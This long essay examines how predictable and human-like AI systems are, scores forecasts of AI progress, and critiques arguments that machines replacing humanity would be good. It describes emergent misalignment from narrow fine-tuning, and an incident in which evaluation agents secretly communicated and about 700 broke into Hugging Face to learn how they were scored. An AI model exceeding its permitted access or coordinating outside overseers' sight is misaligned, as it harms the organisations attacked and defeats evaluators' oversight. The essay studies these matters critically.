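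Error consistency can be misleadingly low when one side is much more accurate than the other. In the silhouette test, people averaged 75% and the networks 54%. Even if the networks had failed on every picture that people failed on, the two could have agreed on at most 79% of pictures. Chance agreement was 52%, so error consistency could have been at most about 0.56. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) argues that such gaps in accuracy partly explain the low values in earlier work. In its own comparison with choices decoded from monkeys' brain activity, the average was 0.13 between networks and monkeys, and only 0.22 between the monkeys themselves.

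Error consistency also ignores which wrong answers people and networks give, as *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) points out. If a person mistakes a cat for a dog and a network mistakes it for a lorry, the formula counts that as agreement.

Recent language models share more of people's difficulties, at least in reasoning. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compared models and people on 160 problems about finding the best explanation for something. The share of models that solved a problem correlated at 0.67 with the share of people who did. People averaged 79% overall, but only 49% on problems that at least three-quarters of the models got wrong. Pooling many models and many people hides individual differences, so the correlation doesn't mean that one model's mistakes would closely match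 one person's.

AI systems are less human-like in vision. *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (2025) gave models six chart-reading tests. On every test, people's mistakes were far more similar to one another's than to the models'.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents 544 questions meant to be easy for people and hard for AI, in groups of four close variants. One asks how many of the coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

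The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. With several tries, they got at least one answer right in every group, so they were not simply missing an ability. But when a model had to be right every time, across repeats and variants, the average fell to 86%. Random errors alone would explain some of that fall, since a model that is right 97% of the time will get four answers in a row right only 0.97⁴ ≈ 89% of the time. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less there than with text.

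The exam can't be used to estimate how often AI fails at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong and a failure would look absurd to people. The failures are real, but they may not be typical of how AI handles easy tasks. The gap is also shrinking, since Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress by leading models over six months.

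### Guessing what a model can do

Someone who trusts a model with a job after asking it a few questions is predicting how well it will do that job. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people make such predictions. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements across 79 kinds of task.

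Most random pairs of questions led nobody to change their mind. When people did change their minds, the changes were regular enough for a small language model to learn to predict them. People tended to react more to a wrong answer than to a right one, particularly when the question was easy.

People misjudged what a model could do when its abilities were not combined as they would be in a person. After one model answered a question about how households save and spend, people became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it got the arithmetic wrong. It also kept track of the players in one football puzzle but not in an almost identical one.

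Vafa and colleagues give an example of how a more capable model can be less useful. Suppose model A can do only arithmetic, while model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable calculus that students learn first. After trying both, a user gives A only arithmetic but assumes that B can do all three. If the user gives B equal numbers of each kind of problem, B gets 67% right, while A gets 100% of its arithmetic problems right.

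The researchers then used their model of human expectations to score how well eight language models matched those expectations. GPT-4 had the best score (0.57) when right and wrong answers mattered equally, but the worst (0.379) when mistakes mattered so much that a user would want to be 99% sure. The reversal is small, though, because the best score in the second case was only 0.392.

These models are old, and Vafa and colleagues expected people's guesses to change as they got used to AI. Predicting AI performance has also become a different problem. On Humanity's First Exam, someone who always predicted that a leading model would be right would be correct about 97% of the time, even though the questions were chosen because models had failed them. Predicting which answers will be wrong is much harder, and if the same model passes and fails the same question on different tries, studying the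 model will not let a user predict the result of the next try.

Models' opinions are often steadier than people's. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) asked people and nine models questions about values, then asked the same questions reworded. People gave the same answer about 85% of the time. One model did so about 90% of the time, and the other eight always did. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) found more variation. Models contradicted their own earlier answers 13% of the time on average, ranging from 5% for Claude Opus 5 to 21% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. They disagreed with one another 22% of the time.

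### Narrow training with broad effects

Users test the model they are going to use, but developers also have to predict how a model will change when they fine-tune it, or train it further on a smaller set of examples. When Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on computer code with security holes, the models began to behave badly in conversations unrelated to code. This effect is known as emergent misalignment. According to *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), other researchers have since produced it with bad medical advice and with examples of cheating at tasks.

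Narrow training can have a large effect on how a model answers questions about other subjects. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) describes three models narrowly trained in medicine, finance or sport. On 168 questions from outside those subjects, each asked eight times, they gave misaligned answers 27%, 35% and 27% of the time.

Studies differ on how reliably emergent misalignment occurs. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found it in all four models tested, with each of three sets of training data. But *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an attempt to reproduce it in 12 open-weight models, where only two, both among the largest, showed it consistently when the training was repeated. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that the measured rate can shift substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and that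 the usual measure can count a general loss of ability as bad intentions. Percentages from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

Before publishing, Betley's team asked researchers how surprising they would find each of a long list of possible results, and the researchers rated the real ones as highly surprising. Such ratings are weaker evidence than forecasts with probabilities, but they avoid the hindsight that makes most discoveries look obvious.

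Good behaviour before fine-tuning was also a poor guide, since the models in *Alignment Pretraining* that had behaved best beforehand were still susceptible. Measurements inside the network look more promising. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded models' internal responses to test questions before any narrow training and used them to predict the models' alignment scores on those questions afterwards. Developers with access to a model's internals may therefore be able to foresee changes that people who only talk to it cannot.

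The leading explanation of emergent misalignment suggests that these models are more human-like than alien. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* cites studies that traced the effect to features of the network that represent personas, or kinds of character. On this account, training on insecure code makes the model act like the sort of person who would write it. Training on harmless data, such as outdated classifications of birds, can also unexpectedly shift the identity a model adopts. Human readers would draw similar inferences, and would guess that the author of a list of obsolete bird names lived long ago. However, it was surprising that a model would turn such an inference into its own behaviour. Researchers still dispute why narrow training has such broad effects, so this explanation may be incomplete.

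### Games of cooperation

Repeated games test how a system treats others when each side can respond to what the other did. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but in any single round each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Over many rounds, players can reward cooperation and punish defection.

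Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 and two earlier models play against one another and against simple programmed strategies. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if the other player defected once, GPT-4 defected in every later round. This is harsh on a partner who may have defected by mistake, but it makes GPT-4's moves after a defection very easy to predict.

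GPT-4 did worse in the Battle of the Sexes, in which each player prefers a different outcome but both would rather choose the same one than be apart. Players can solve this by taking turns, but GPT-4 failed to do so even when its partner alternated. Akata and colleagues added games with human players to the version of the study they published in a journal in 2025. GPT-4 coordinated better with people when the researchers asked it to predict the other player's move before choosing its own, so its earlier failure was at least partly due to how they had prompted it.

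These models are several generations old, so we can infer little from the results about how current models would play, but they are still a useful warning about one-off tests. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many evaluations treat each decision in isolation, although people's choices depend on what happened before. A model could cooperate in the first round as often as people do and then react differently to a betrayal.

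### A model trained to predict people

The best-known evidence that language models can behave like people comes from a model trained to do so. In *Centaur* (2024; published in *Nature* in 2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues further trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight language model, on Psych-101, a collection of more than ten million choices that people made in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than existing psychological models did, and it continued to work when the researchers changed the story around a task.

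Centaur's critics accept its predictions but dispute what they show. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism for how people choose. The same method would probably fit any data with statistical regularities, including data that didn't come from people. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that matching outputs can't establish that two systems produced them in the same way, because two systems can give the same answers even if only one of them thinks.

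The critics are right about mechanism, but someone who wants to know how an AI will treat people cares mainly about what it does. For them, it would be good news if the AI's outputs matched humans', provided the match held in new situations.

A simpler reason Centaur is weak evidence about AI in general is that its makers trained it to imitate human choices, while most models are built for other purposes. In *CogGym*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 50 general-purpose models, released between April 2024 and April 2026, on 258 experiments about everyday reasoning. Many of the questions, such as who is most to blame when several people contributed to an accident, have no correct answer. They compared the models' average answers with people's using R², the square of the correlation.

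| Type of experiment | Best model's fit to people (R²) | Fit between two halves of the human data (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Video | 0.43 | 0.92 |

An R² of 0.59 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.77, so the best models capture a good deal of how people judge such cases. Larger and newer models were closer to people, but they improved much more slowly here than on tests of mathematics, science and programming. The models also gave almost the same answer each time they were asked a question, whereas people's answers varied.

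### Whether unlikeness causes unpredictability

Human-likeness and predictability can clearly occur separately. GPT-4 refused to forgive, and some models never changed their opinions when a question was reworded. Both behaviors were unlike people's and unusually easy to predict. Emergent misalignment surprised researchers, yet it may depend on models having learned human characters well. So even if the argument that most possible minds are strange is sound, it does not show that AI must be hard to predict.

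But Vafa and colleagues' results suggest that AI systems are hard to predict partly because they differ from humans. People had no record of the model's past performance, so they assumed that its abilities went together as a person's do. Almost all human economists can add, for example, so nobody checks whether they can. The forecasts failed when this assumption was wrong. These errors came from judging the model by analogy with people, so they should shrink when forecasters have test results to use instead.

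Muttenthaler and colleagues' experiment is the closest to a direct test, because they made existing networks more human-like and measured what else changed. Every model became more accurate on a set of photographs that often fool networks, by up to 9.5 percentage points. The networks' uncertainty also matched people's hesitation more closely. On comparisons between very different categories, its correlation with people's response times rose from between −0.01 and 0.18 to about 0.5. A system that is uncertain about the same cases as its users gives them a warning they can understand. But the extra training also supplied useful information about how objects relate, which could have improved accuracy even without making the networks more human-like.

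The researchers also didn't ask anyone to predict the networks' mistakes. A simple addition would be to show people a set of pictures, ask which ones each version of a network will get wrong, and see whether they predict better for the more human-like version. The two versions would need to be equally accurate, since people could otherwise do better on the more accurate one just by guessing that it will be right. Half the participants should first see a long record of the network's past answers. If less human-like networks are harder to predict mainly because people reason by analogy, that record should remove most of the difference in how well people predict the two versions.

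The evidence so far supports treating AI systems' differences from humans as one of several causes of their unpredictability. Another is inconsistency, as when a model solves a question on one try and fails it on the next. Making a model more human-like would not necessarily fix this, because people are inconsistent too. Test results can make a system much easier to predict despite its differences from humans, but only while the system and its circumstances stay roughly as they were during testing. Emergent misalignment shows that a little additional training can make these results out of date.

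## What has been built so far, compared with the forecasts

The most general AI systems of late 2026 are language models that work as agents, not robots or copies of human brains. They write and run code, look things up, send messages and check results, alone or in large teams. Etzioni and Weld's softbot of 1994 is the early proposal closest to these systems.

### What the agents can do

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a flow that starts smoothly can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, worth $1 million each. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, presents a proof by the company's agents that the flow can break down when a smooth outside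 force acts on the fluid.

OpenAI's staff set agents to work on all the open Millennium problems on 1 September. They asked some groups to prove that fluids always stay smooth and others to prove that they don't. About 100 agents first settled a related question about fluids without viscosity in roughly 50 hours. The staff then moved agents over from the other problems, showed them that solution, and used an AI tool to pass the best ideas between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

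People chose the problem, divided up the work and decided which ideas to share. One researcher compared their role to a bumblebee's, according to Metz in *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'*. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) calls the result a milestone and says mathematicians and AI models produced it together. The agents could also build on earlier human work. Quanta Magazine traces the change in expert opinion to 2013, when Thomas Hou and Guo Luo gave strong evidence that the simpler equations, without viscosity, could break down inside a cylinder.

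In May 2026, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could already complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take an expert about three hours. In AI research, the best AI score on a set of seven open-ended machine learning problems was 1.13 at the end of 2025, compared with 1 for human experts, according to Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress. That run covered only five of the problems. The problems have clear goals and quick feedback, both of which much real research lacks.

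### Robots in factories, homes and on roads

Robots have advanced more slowly. In January 2026, the Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* called humanoid robots promising for specialised jobs in industry and healthcare and considered some ready for low-risk settings, but it listed cost, complexity, energy use, safety and the quality of training data as obstacles to wide adoption. Language models learned from text that people had already written, but nobody had a comparable store of recorded movements for robots to learn from.

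Simpler robots have been common for years. Robot arms weld cars, and millions of homes have a robot vacuum cleaner. The best-known, the Roomba, came from a company that Rodney Brooks co-founded. Like Brooks's office robots, early Roombas worked without a map. The approach produced a successful appliance but has not led to general intelligence.

Self-driving taxis provided about 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips in late 2024, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The median forecast from experts on the institute's LEAP panel was 7.3% for 2027 and 20% for 2030. The superforecaster Dan Mayland expected the share to double every year, which gives 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030.

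The two forecasts are nearly the same for 2030 but imply very different paths. The experts' figures require the share to triple every year until 2027 and then grow by only about 40% a year. Mayland suspects that other panellists gave too little weight to regulation and the work of expanding city by city, and compares AI's abilities to a battery that charges faster than it discharges. Brooks is more sceptical about replacing human labour with humanoids, and argues that technologies that reshaped economies needed more than 50 years of continuous large-scale use.

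The share of taxi trips depends on permits, fleet size and how well the cars drive, so a low share would not prove that the technology had failed. Still, Moravec's paradox would predict the contrast with mathematics.

### Early predictions about the route

A few participants at AGI-09 expected robotics to lead to AGI in the relatively near term. Seventeen years later that looks wrong, since the most general systems came from language modelling. The majority, who thought robotics was probably unnecessary, seem closer to right so far, though nobody can be sure until an AGI exists.

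Goertzel and colleagues report that one participant predicted that within thirty years, or by 2039, computers would probably do virtually all the intellectual work of trained people for pennies an hour. The same participant expected AGI to make capable robots cheaper. In that view, robots are a result of AGI rather than the way to reach it, which fits events better than the robotics enthusiasts' view does.

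The group's doubts about money have proved less accurate. Several participants thought that $100 billion a year would even slow progress, by turning researchers into administrators. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of $130 billion in private AI investment worldwide in 2024. That figure covers much more than AGI research, so it doesn't quite match the scenario in the survey, but progress clearly did not slow down. Participants who had stressed theoretical breakthroughs by a few people could reply that today's language models depend on the transformer, a network design that eight researchers published in 2017.

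Yamakawa predicted that HLMI would arrive between 2017 and 2025, but it did not. At the end of 2025, the best AI agent failed more than a quarter of the tasks on OSWorld, a test of simple computer work such as adding page numbers to a document, and no machine could do most human professions. Yamakawa's prediction may still turn out to be closer than most. If a machine meets the 2012 definition in 2030, the end of Yamakawa's window will have been off by five years and the median respondent's date of 2040 by ten.

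### The Turing test and top-level science

The AGI-09 participants also disagreed about whether AI would pass the Turing test before it did science worthy of a Nobel Prize. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes the best-known recent Turing tests, which Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran. Each judge exchanged text messages with a person and an AI at the same time, then said which was the person. In some games the model had instructions to play an introverted young person who knew internet slang. Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, adds results from a longer version with 205 new participants.

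| Machine | Instructions | Length of chat | Judges who took it for the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Play a character | 5 minutes | 73% |
| GPT-4.5 | No character | 5 minutes | 36% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Play a character | 5 minutes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No character | 5 minutes | 38% |
| ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot | None | 5 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-5 | Play a character | 15 minutes | 59% |
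| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Play a character | 15 minutes | 56% |
| ELIZA | None | 15 minutes | 17% |

Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of games, but they would have picked it only half the time if they could not tell it from a person. Reversing every verdict would have given the right answer in 73% of games, so the conversations did contain clues, and the judges misread them. They tended to take typing errors, gaps in knowledge and informality as signs of a person. LLaMa's 56% was closer to true indistinguishability.

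*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) argues that an experiment was done badly if its human players score below 50%, and that current experiments prove only that developers can optimise AI for a very simple version of the test. The complaint about simplicity is fair, because a judge with an hour and some training might do much better. But a low score for the humans doesn't by itself show that the experiment was badly run, since the judges may have an outdated idea of how a machine writes.

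Other versions of the test had similar results. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a language model passed in Finnish, in an experiment that 36 people completed. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) made the task harder by asking a model to imitate a particular person, using ten years of that person's messages. Friends and colleagues picked the real person over the model in 13 of 20 rounds. When the model competed instead with a friend imitating the same person, they picked the model in 7 of 10 rounds. Guessing would produce results at least this uneven 26% and 34% of the time, respectively, so these two samples are too small to show whether the model or its human competitor was better.

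AI judges are even easier to fool. Qubit's *Az AI sem ismeri fel az AI-t a fordított Turing-teszten* (2026) describes an experiment in which seven models from around mid-2025 questioned hidden partners. The models recognised another AI in only 3 of 49 tests when it had minimal instructions to act human, and never when it had detailed ones. They correctly identified people in 123 of 140 tests, but this shows little skill, because they called almost every partner human.

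Which milestone came first depends on how strictly each is defined. GPT-4.5 passed the five-minute test in 2025, before the Navier–Stokes proof. But AI Impacts notes that the AGI-09 organisers told participants who asked to think of a one-hour test, because chatbots might pass a five-minute one by cheating. Fifteen minutes is also well short of an hour. "Nobel-quality" science is hard to define too. There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, and in 2024 part of the chemistry prize went to the makers of AlphaFold, an AI program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Someone who credits the program with that work could say that Nobel-quality science came first, although AlphaFold has only one skill and the AGI-09 question was about general AI.

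Participants had argued that a machine would have to hide its strengths or fake human quirks to pass the Turing test, and they expected this to make the test much harder. GPT-4.5 did twice as well when it had a character to play, but getting it to play one took only written instructions.

### The panel's forecast for a Millennium problem

In mid-2025, LEAP asked for the probability that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem. The median expert said 20.4% by the end of 2030 and 60% by the end of 2040. Superforecasters gave almost the same figure for 2030, 20.5%. OpenAI's agents solved one of these problems, Navier–Stokes, about fourteen months later.

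The Brier score is a common way to score such forecasts. Take the probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and square the result. Lower is better, and always answering 50% earns 0.25. Treating the question as settled gives:

| Forecaster | By 2030 | Brier score | By 2040 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert | 20.4% | 0.63 | 60% | 0.16 |
| Dan Mayland | 40% | 0.36 | 80% | 0.04 |

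The experts' forecasts were less accurate than a 50% guess for the earlier date and more accurate for the later one. A single event can't show that their probabilities were wrong, because events with a 20% chance happen one time in five. The speed of the result is stronger evidence, because if the experts had spread their 20% evenly over the period to 2030, only about 4% would have fallen in the fourteen months before the proof appeared.

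However, the question has not formally resolved. LEAP relies on the Clay Mathematics Institute, which requires publication in a suitable outlet, a two-year wait after publication, and general acceptance by mathematicians. So the panel's separate question about 2027 should resolve as "no", even though AI solved the problem in 2026. Recognition by 2030 is not certain either, because the institute took seven years to recognise the proof of the Poincaré conjecture. Forecasters who knew the rules may have thought AI was much more than 20% likely to solve the problem by 2030, but doubted that the institute would recognise the solution in time. Mayland, who had read the rules, gave 2% for 2027.

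Mayland's forecast for 2030 was higher mainly because Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. His prediction was a few months early and named the wrong company, but it was much closer than the panel's forecast. It is only one prediction, though, and people tend to remember bold predictions that come true.

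Seventeen forecasters on Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) gave a 26.5% chance before 2030, with a median date of December 2035. The word "independently" would make the event harder to score, because OpenAI's staff moved ideas between groups of agents and someone could reasonably say this system didn't operate independently. LEAP's wording avoids most of that dispute because substantial assistance counts.

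### Forecasts for a single year

Forecasts over shorter periods can be checked against more results. At the start of 2025, a group of 421 people, most with some experience in AI, predicted where AI would stand at the end of the year. Epoch AI compared their median answers with what happened.

| Measure | When they answered | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended AI research problems (expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
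| Fixing faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Professional cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

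The forecasters predicted test scores well but were much less accurate about what happened outside the tests. Revenue was nearly double their estimate, while public concern hardly rose. Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that with a corrected figure they would still have forecast no more than about $19 billion.

Half of this group expected HLMI by 2030. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says the accuracy of their benchmark forecasts would "naively" suggest that HLMI is on track for that year. But people who expected HLMI after 2030 predicted the scores equally well, so the results don't favour either timeline. The survey's definition of HLMI covered every task, which seems to include physical ones, but none of these measures involved a robot.

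LEAP's experts were more cautious. In mid-2025, when the best FrontierMath score was 19%, their median forecast for the end of 2030 was 75%. By the end of 2025, the best score had risen almost two-fifths of the way from 19% to 75%.

### Why the 76% is hard to score

A system can solve a famous problem without being able to do most other work, so the Navier–Stokes proof does not refute the 76% of AAAI respondents who doubted that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI. Only an AGI could prove them wrong. The statement also had no deadline, so supporters of scaling can always ask for more time.

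Even an AGI might not settle whether current approaches were enough. When the respondents answered, "current approaches" could have meant only larger networks trained to predict more text, or it could also have included reinforcement learning and programs that let a model search or run code, both of which already existed. Large teams of agents were less familiar, but someone could count them as another way to use more computing power on the same model.

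OpenAI's system used tools and thousands of agents as well as a more capable model, and the company did not publish tests of the system with each component removed in turn. People can therefore cite it as evidence for scaling because of the size of the effort, or against scaling because it relied on more than the model. It is just as hard to judge whether the 84% who thought neural networks alone were insufficient were right, since the agents could run code while they worked.

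A future survey could keep respondents from interpreting "current" differently by listing the methods that count. For example, respondents could estimate the probability that, by 2035, a system meeting a stated definition of AGI will consist of a neural network trained on text, images and rewards, with ordinary software tools but no new kind of network.

### Agents among people

Evidence from real incidents of how AI treats people is harder to interpret than a test score. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's investigation, published that August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluators scored the test.

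These agents found an unexpected way to reach a goal, which 82% of Grace and colleagues' respondents thought likely of systems in 2043. They also exceeded the limits placed on them, which weakens Dietterich's reassurance that systems would have very limited permission to act. Their apparent motive for breaking into another organisation, to learn how they would be assessed, was not especially alien, since students also want to know how examiners will mark them.

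The figure of 700 does not represent 700 independent decisions, because the agents were in contact. A few influential messages may have drawn in many of them. The incident shows what a connected group of such agents can do, but not how often one agent working alone will break its rules.

Some problems come from how people deploy AI rather than from any choice by the machine. Wellyanto and colleagues note that commercial assistants can now connect to a user's archive of private messages. The strongest public objection to one such product was that the people at the other end of those conversations had never agreed to it. An assistant could follow its owner's instructions and still expose those people. Similarly, in the Turing test, which Jones calls "a game about lying" for the models, the models lied because researchers had told them to pass as human, so the results show that models can deceive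 people but not that they are inclined to.

Reports from the field are also a biased sample, because surprising behaviour is more likely to be reported than ordinary behaviour. Suppose agents do something alarming in 1 of every 10,000 sessions, and half of those cases become public, compared with one in a million ordinary sessions. A million sessions would then produce 100 alarming cases, 50 of them public, and about one public account of an ordinary session. About 98% of the published accounts would describe alarming behaviour, although it occurred in 0.01% of sessions.

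Incidents can also be undercounted, because companies have reasons to keep embarrassing cases quiet and some misconduct may go unnoticed. A company that investigates thoroughly and publishes what it finds will appear more dangerous than one that barely looks. Because of these biases and the rising number of sessions, a count of incidents can't show whether agents are becoming safer, even if it rises every year.

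To estimate a rate, outside investigators would need to draw sessions at random from a company's records and publish how many they examined and how many went wrong. They should sample teams of agents separately from agents working alone, since the July incident depended on contact between agents. Measuring very rare events would still take enormous samples. If investigators found no serious misconduct in 3,000 randomly chosen sessions, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000.

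## The claim that humanity is a transient stage

Some researchers expect machines eventually to take humanity's place and consider this acceptable or even good. People can hold the forecast without the value judgement, or the reverse. The writer Samuel Butler made the forecast in 1863 but urged his readers to destroy every machine. The philosopher Derek Shiller makes the value judgement without predicting that anyone will act on it.

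### Four outcomes that people call replacement

| Outcome | People | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | All die | May carry on, or may fail soon afterwards |
| Loss of control | Survive, but no longer decide what happens | Make the important decisions |
| Merger | Add artificial parts until little of their biology remains | Become part of people |
| Peaceful succession | Have fewer children until few or none are left | Continue civilisation |

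Future of Life Institute's *AI Aftermath Scenarios* briefly describes several such futures. In "Zookeeper", an all-powerful AI keeps some people around, who feel like zoo animals. In "Conquerors", AI gets rid of people because it considers them a threat or a waste of resources. In "Descendants", AIs also replace people, but give them a graceful exit, and people feel proud, like parents whose child has surpassed them. Someone could hope for "Descendants" and still dread "Conquerors", even though both end without people.

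Humanity could go extinct without leaving a successor. If someone used AI to design a virus that killed everyone, the power stations would soon stop, and so would the computers. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, a critical commentary, makes a similar distinction among people who would welcome human extinction. Philosophical pessimists and radical environmentalists want there to be no more creatures like us, while others want intelligent machines to take over.

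### From Butler to Sutton

Butler made his forecast in "Darwin among the Machines", a letter to a New Zealand newspaper, four years after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. He argued that machines were improving much faster than animals ever had, and that people already spent much of their time looking after them. He expected people to survive and be treated well, much like domestic animals, but to lose control to the machines. He still wanted people to fight this outcome.

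Later writers were more welcoming. Moravec called future robots our "mind children" and wrote in 1999 that people should "bow out when we can no longer contribute". He apparently didn't expect this to happen all at once. Finney (1997), in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, summarises an earlier Moravec scenario in which AIs in space leave the Earth alone for some time. Minsky asked in a 1994 article whether robots would inherit the Earth, and answered, "Yes, but they will be our children." He also expected people to replace parts of their bodies and brains, so his version is close to a merger.

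Davenport explained his forecast in the comment that PT-AI published. He thought people were already general-purpose learners, so machines could not, in principle, do anything more, but would surpass people through speed, memory and communication. Just before his conclusion, he wrote that it was difficult to decide whether HLMI would be good or bad for mankind, so he was less sure of the value judgement than the conclusion suggests. Of the roughly 70 published comments, his seems to be the only one that both predicts replacement and welcomes it. Dinesh Pothineni, for example, expected people and machines to evolve together, and wrote that taking the back seat was "not an option for us".

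Davenport's comparison with Neanderthals is less reassuring than he intended. Neanderthals were close relatives of modern humans but, apart from some interbreeding, not our ancestors. The two lines had separated hundreds of thousands of years before Neanderthals disappeared, about 40,000 years ago, after modern humans had spread into their territory. Scientists still dispute how far modern humans were responsible. The comparison suggests that machines would displace people as newcomers more than succeed them as descendants.

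Sutton uses the same comparison in Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, where he also gives a four-step argument for the forecast:

1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level, so they will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

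He concludes that succession "to digital intelligence or augmented humans" is inevitable.

The first step is true, but countries can restrain a technology without a world government. They agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, although AI is far more valuable to its owners than those chemicals were. The fourth step needs more support than Sutton gives it. Humans dominate chimpanzees largely through intelligence, but the cleverest people seldom have the most power, and many work for someone else. Even if all four steps are right, they show only who will hold resources and power, and chimpanzees still exist despite having far less of both than humans. The argument therefore supports loss of control or merger, but it needs another step to show that people will cease to exist.

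In *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) accepts that succession could turn out well or badly, but encourages people to feel positive about it and to meet it with courage and pride. He divides the history of the universe into four stages: dust, stars, life and designed things. He calls people, animals and plants "replicators", which can copy themselves without understanding how they work. He thinks the makers of designed minds will understand them and so be able to change them at will.

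The contrast between replicators and designed minds does not fit today's AI very well. Engineers design a neural network's training process but not its finished contents, and they can copy the network perfectly without understanding how it reaches its answers. By Sutton's definition, such a network is closer to a replicator.

Sutton also says people can choose whether to regard AIs as their offspring or as strangers. Patel replies that kinship is little reason to trust AIs with the future, since the Nazis were human and nobody would happily hand the future to them. When Sutton says he is open to change because humanity's record is poor, Patel points out that a Russian who disliked the tsar still had good reason to ask what would come next. Patel would treat AIs as parents treat children, making sure they are honest and refuse to do harm but not planning their lives. Sutton doubts there are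 universal values to teach them, though he agrees that any change should be voluntary.

### Whether evolution makes replacement good

Davenport and Sutton both place the arrival of machines in a long natural story. Spelled out as an argument for welcoming it, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Evolution replaces species with more capable ones.
2. Machines will be more capable than people.
3. So evolution will replace people with machines.
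4. Whatever continues evolution in this way is good.
5. So the replacement of people by machines will be good.

The first premise is a poor description of evolution. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants in a particular place, which often has nothing to do with intelligence. Fish that settled in dark caves lost their eyes. Bacteria have outlasted countless cleverer organisms, and many species have died out without a more capable successor.

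The argument's moral conclusion depends entirely on the fourth premise, which is hard to believe when considered apart from machines. Smallpox was a product of evolution, and people were right to eradicate it. If a new parasite wiped out humanity and flourished, evolution would have continued, but few people would call the result an improvement.

Two imaginary cases show how little evolution contributes to a judgement about humanity's possible successors. In one, machines outcompete people and spread across the galaxy, but have no experiences and do nothing except build more machines. In the other, people deliberately create kind, happy and creative beings that have never competed with anyone. These beings have nearly everything that would make successors worth having, even though the machines are more successful in evolutionary terms. Anyone who prefers the second case is judging successors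 by what their existence would be like and does not need to consider evolution.

Being inevitable wouldn't make humanity's end good either. Everyone will die, but this doesn't make any particular death good or mean that doctors should stop trying to delay it. AI Frontiers' critical essay *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) calls the evolutionary version of the view a "might makes right" ideology. That is fair to anyone who infers that something is good because it wins, but less fair to Sutton, who also appeals to values. The essay quotes him as saying that human extinction would be "OK" if people were really holding the universe back from being the best it could be. This claim about what would make the universe better needs an argument about value.

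### Shiller's argument

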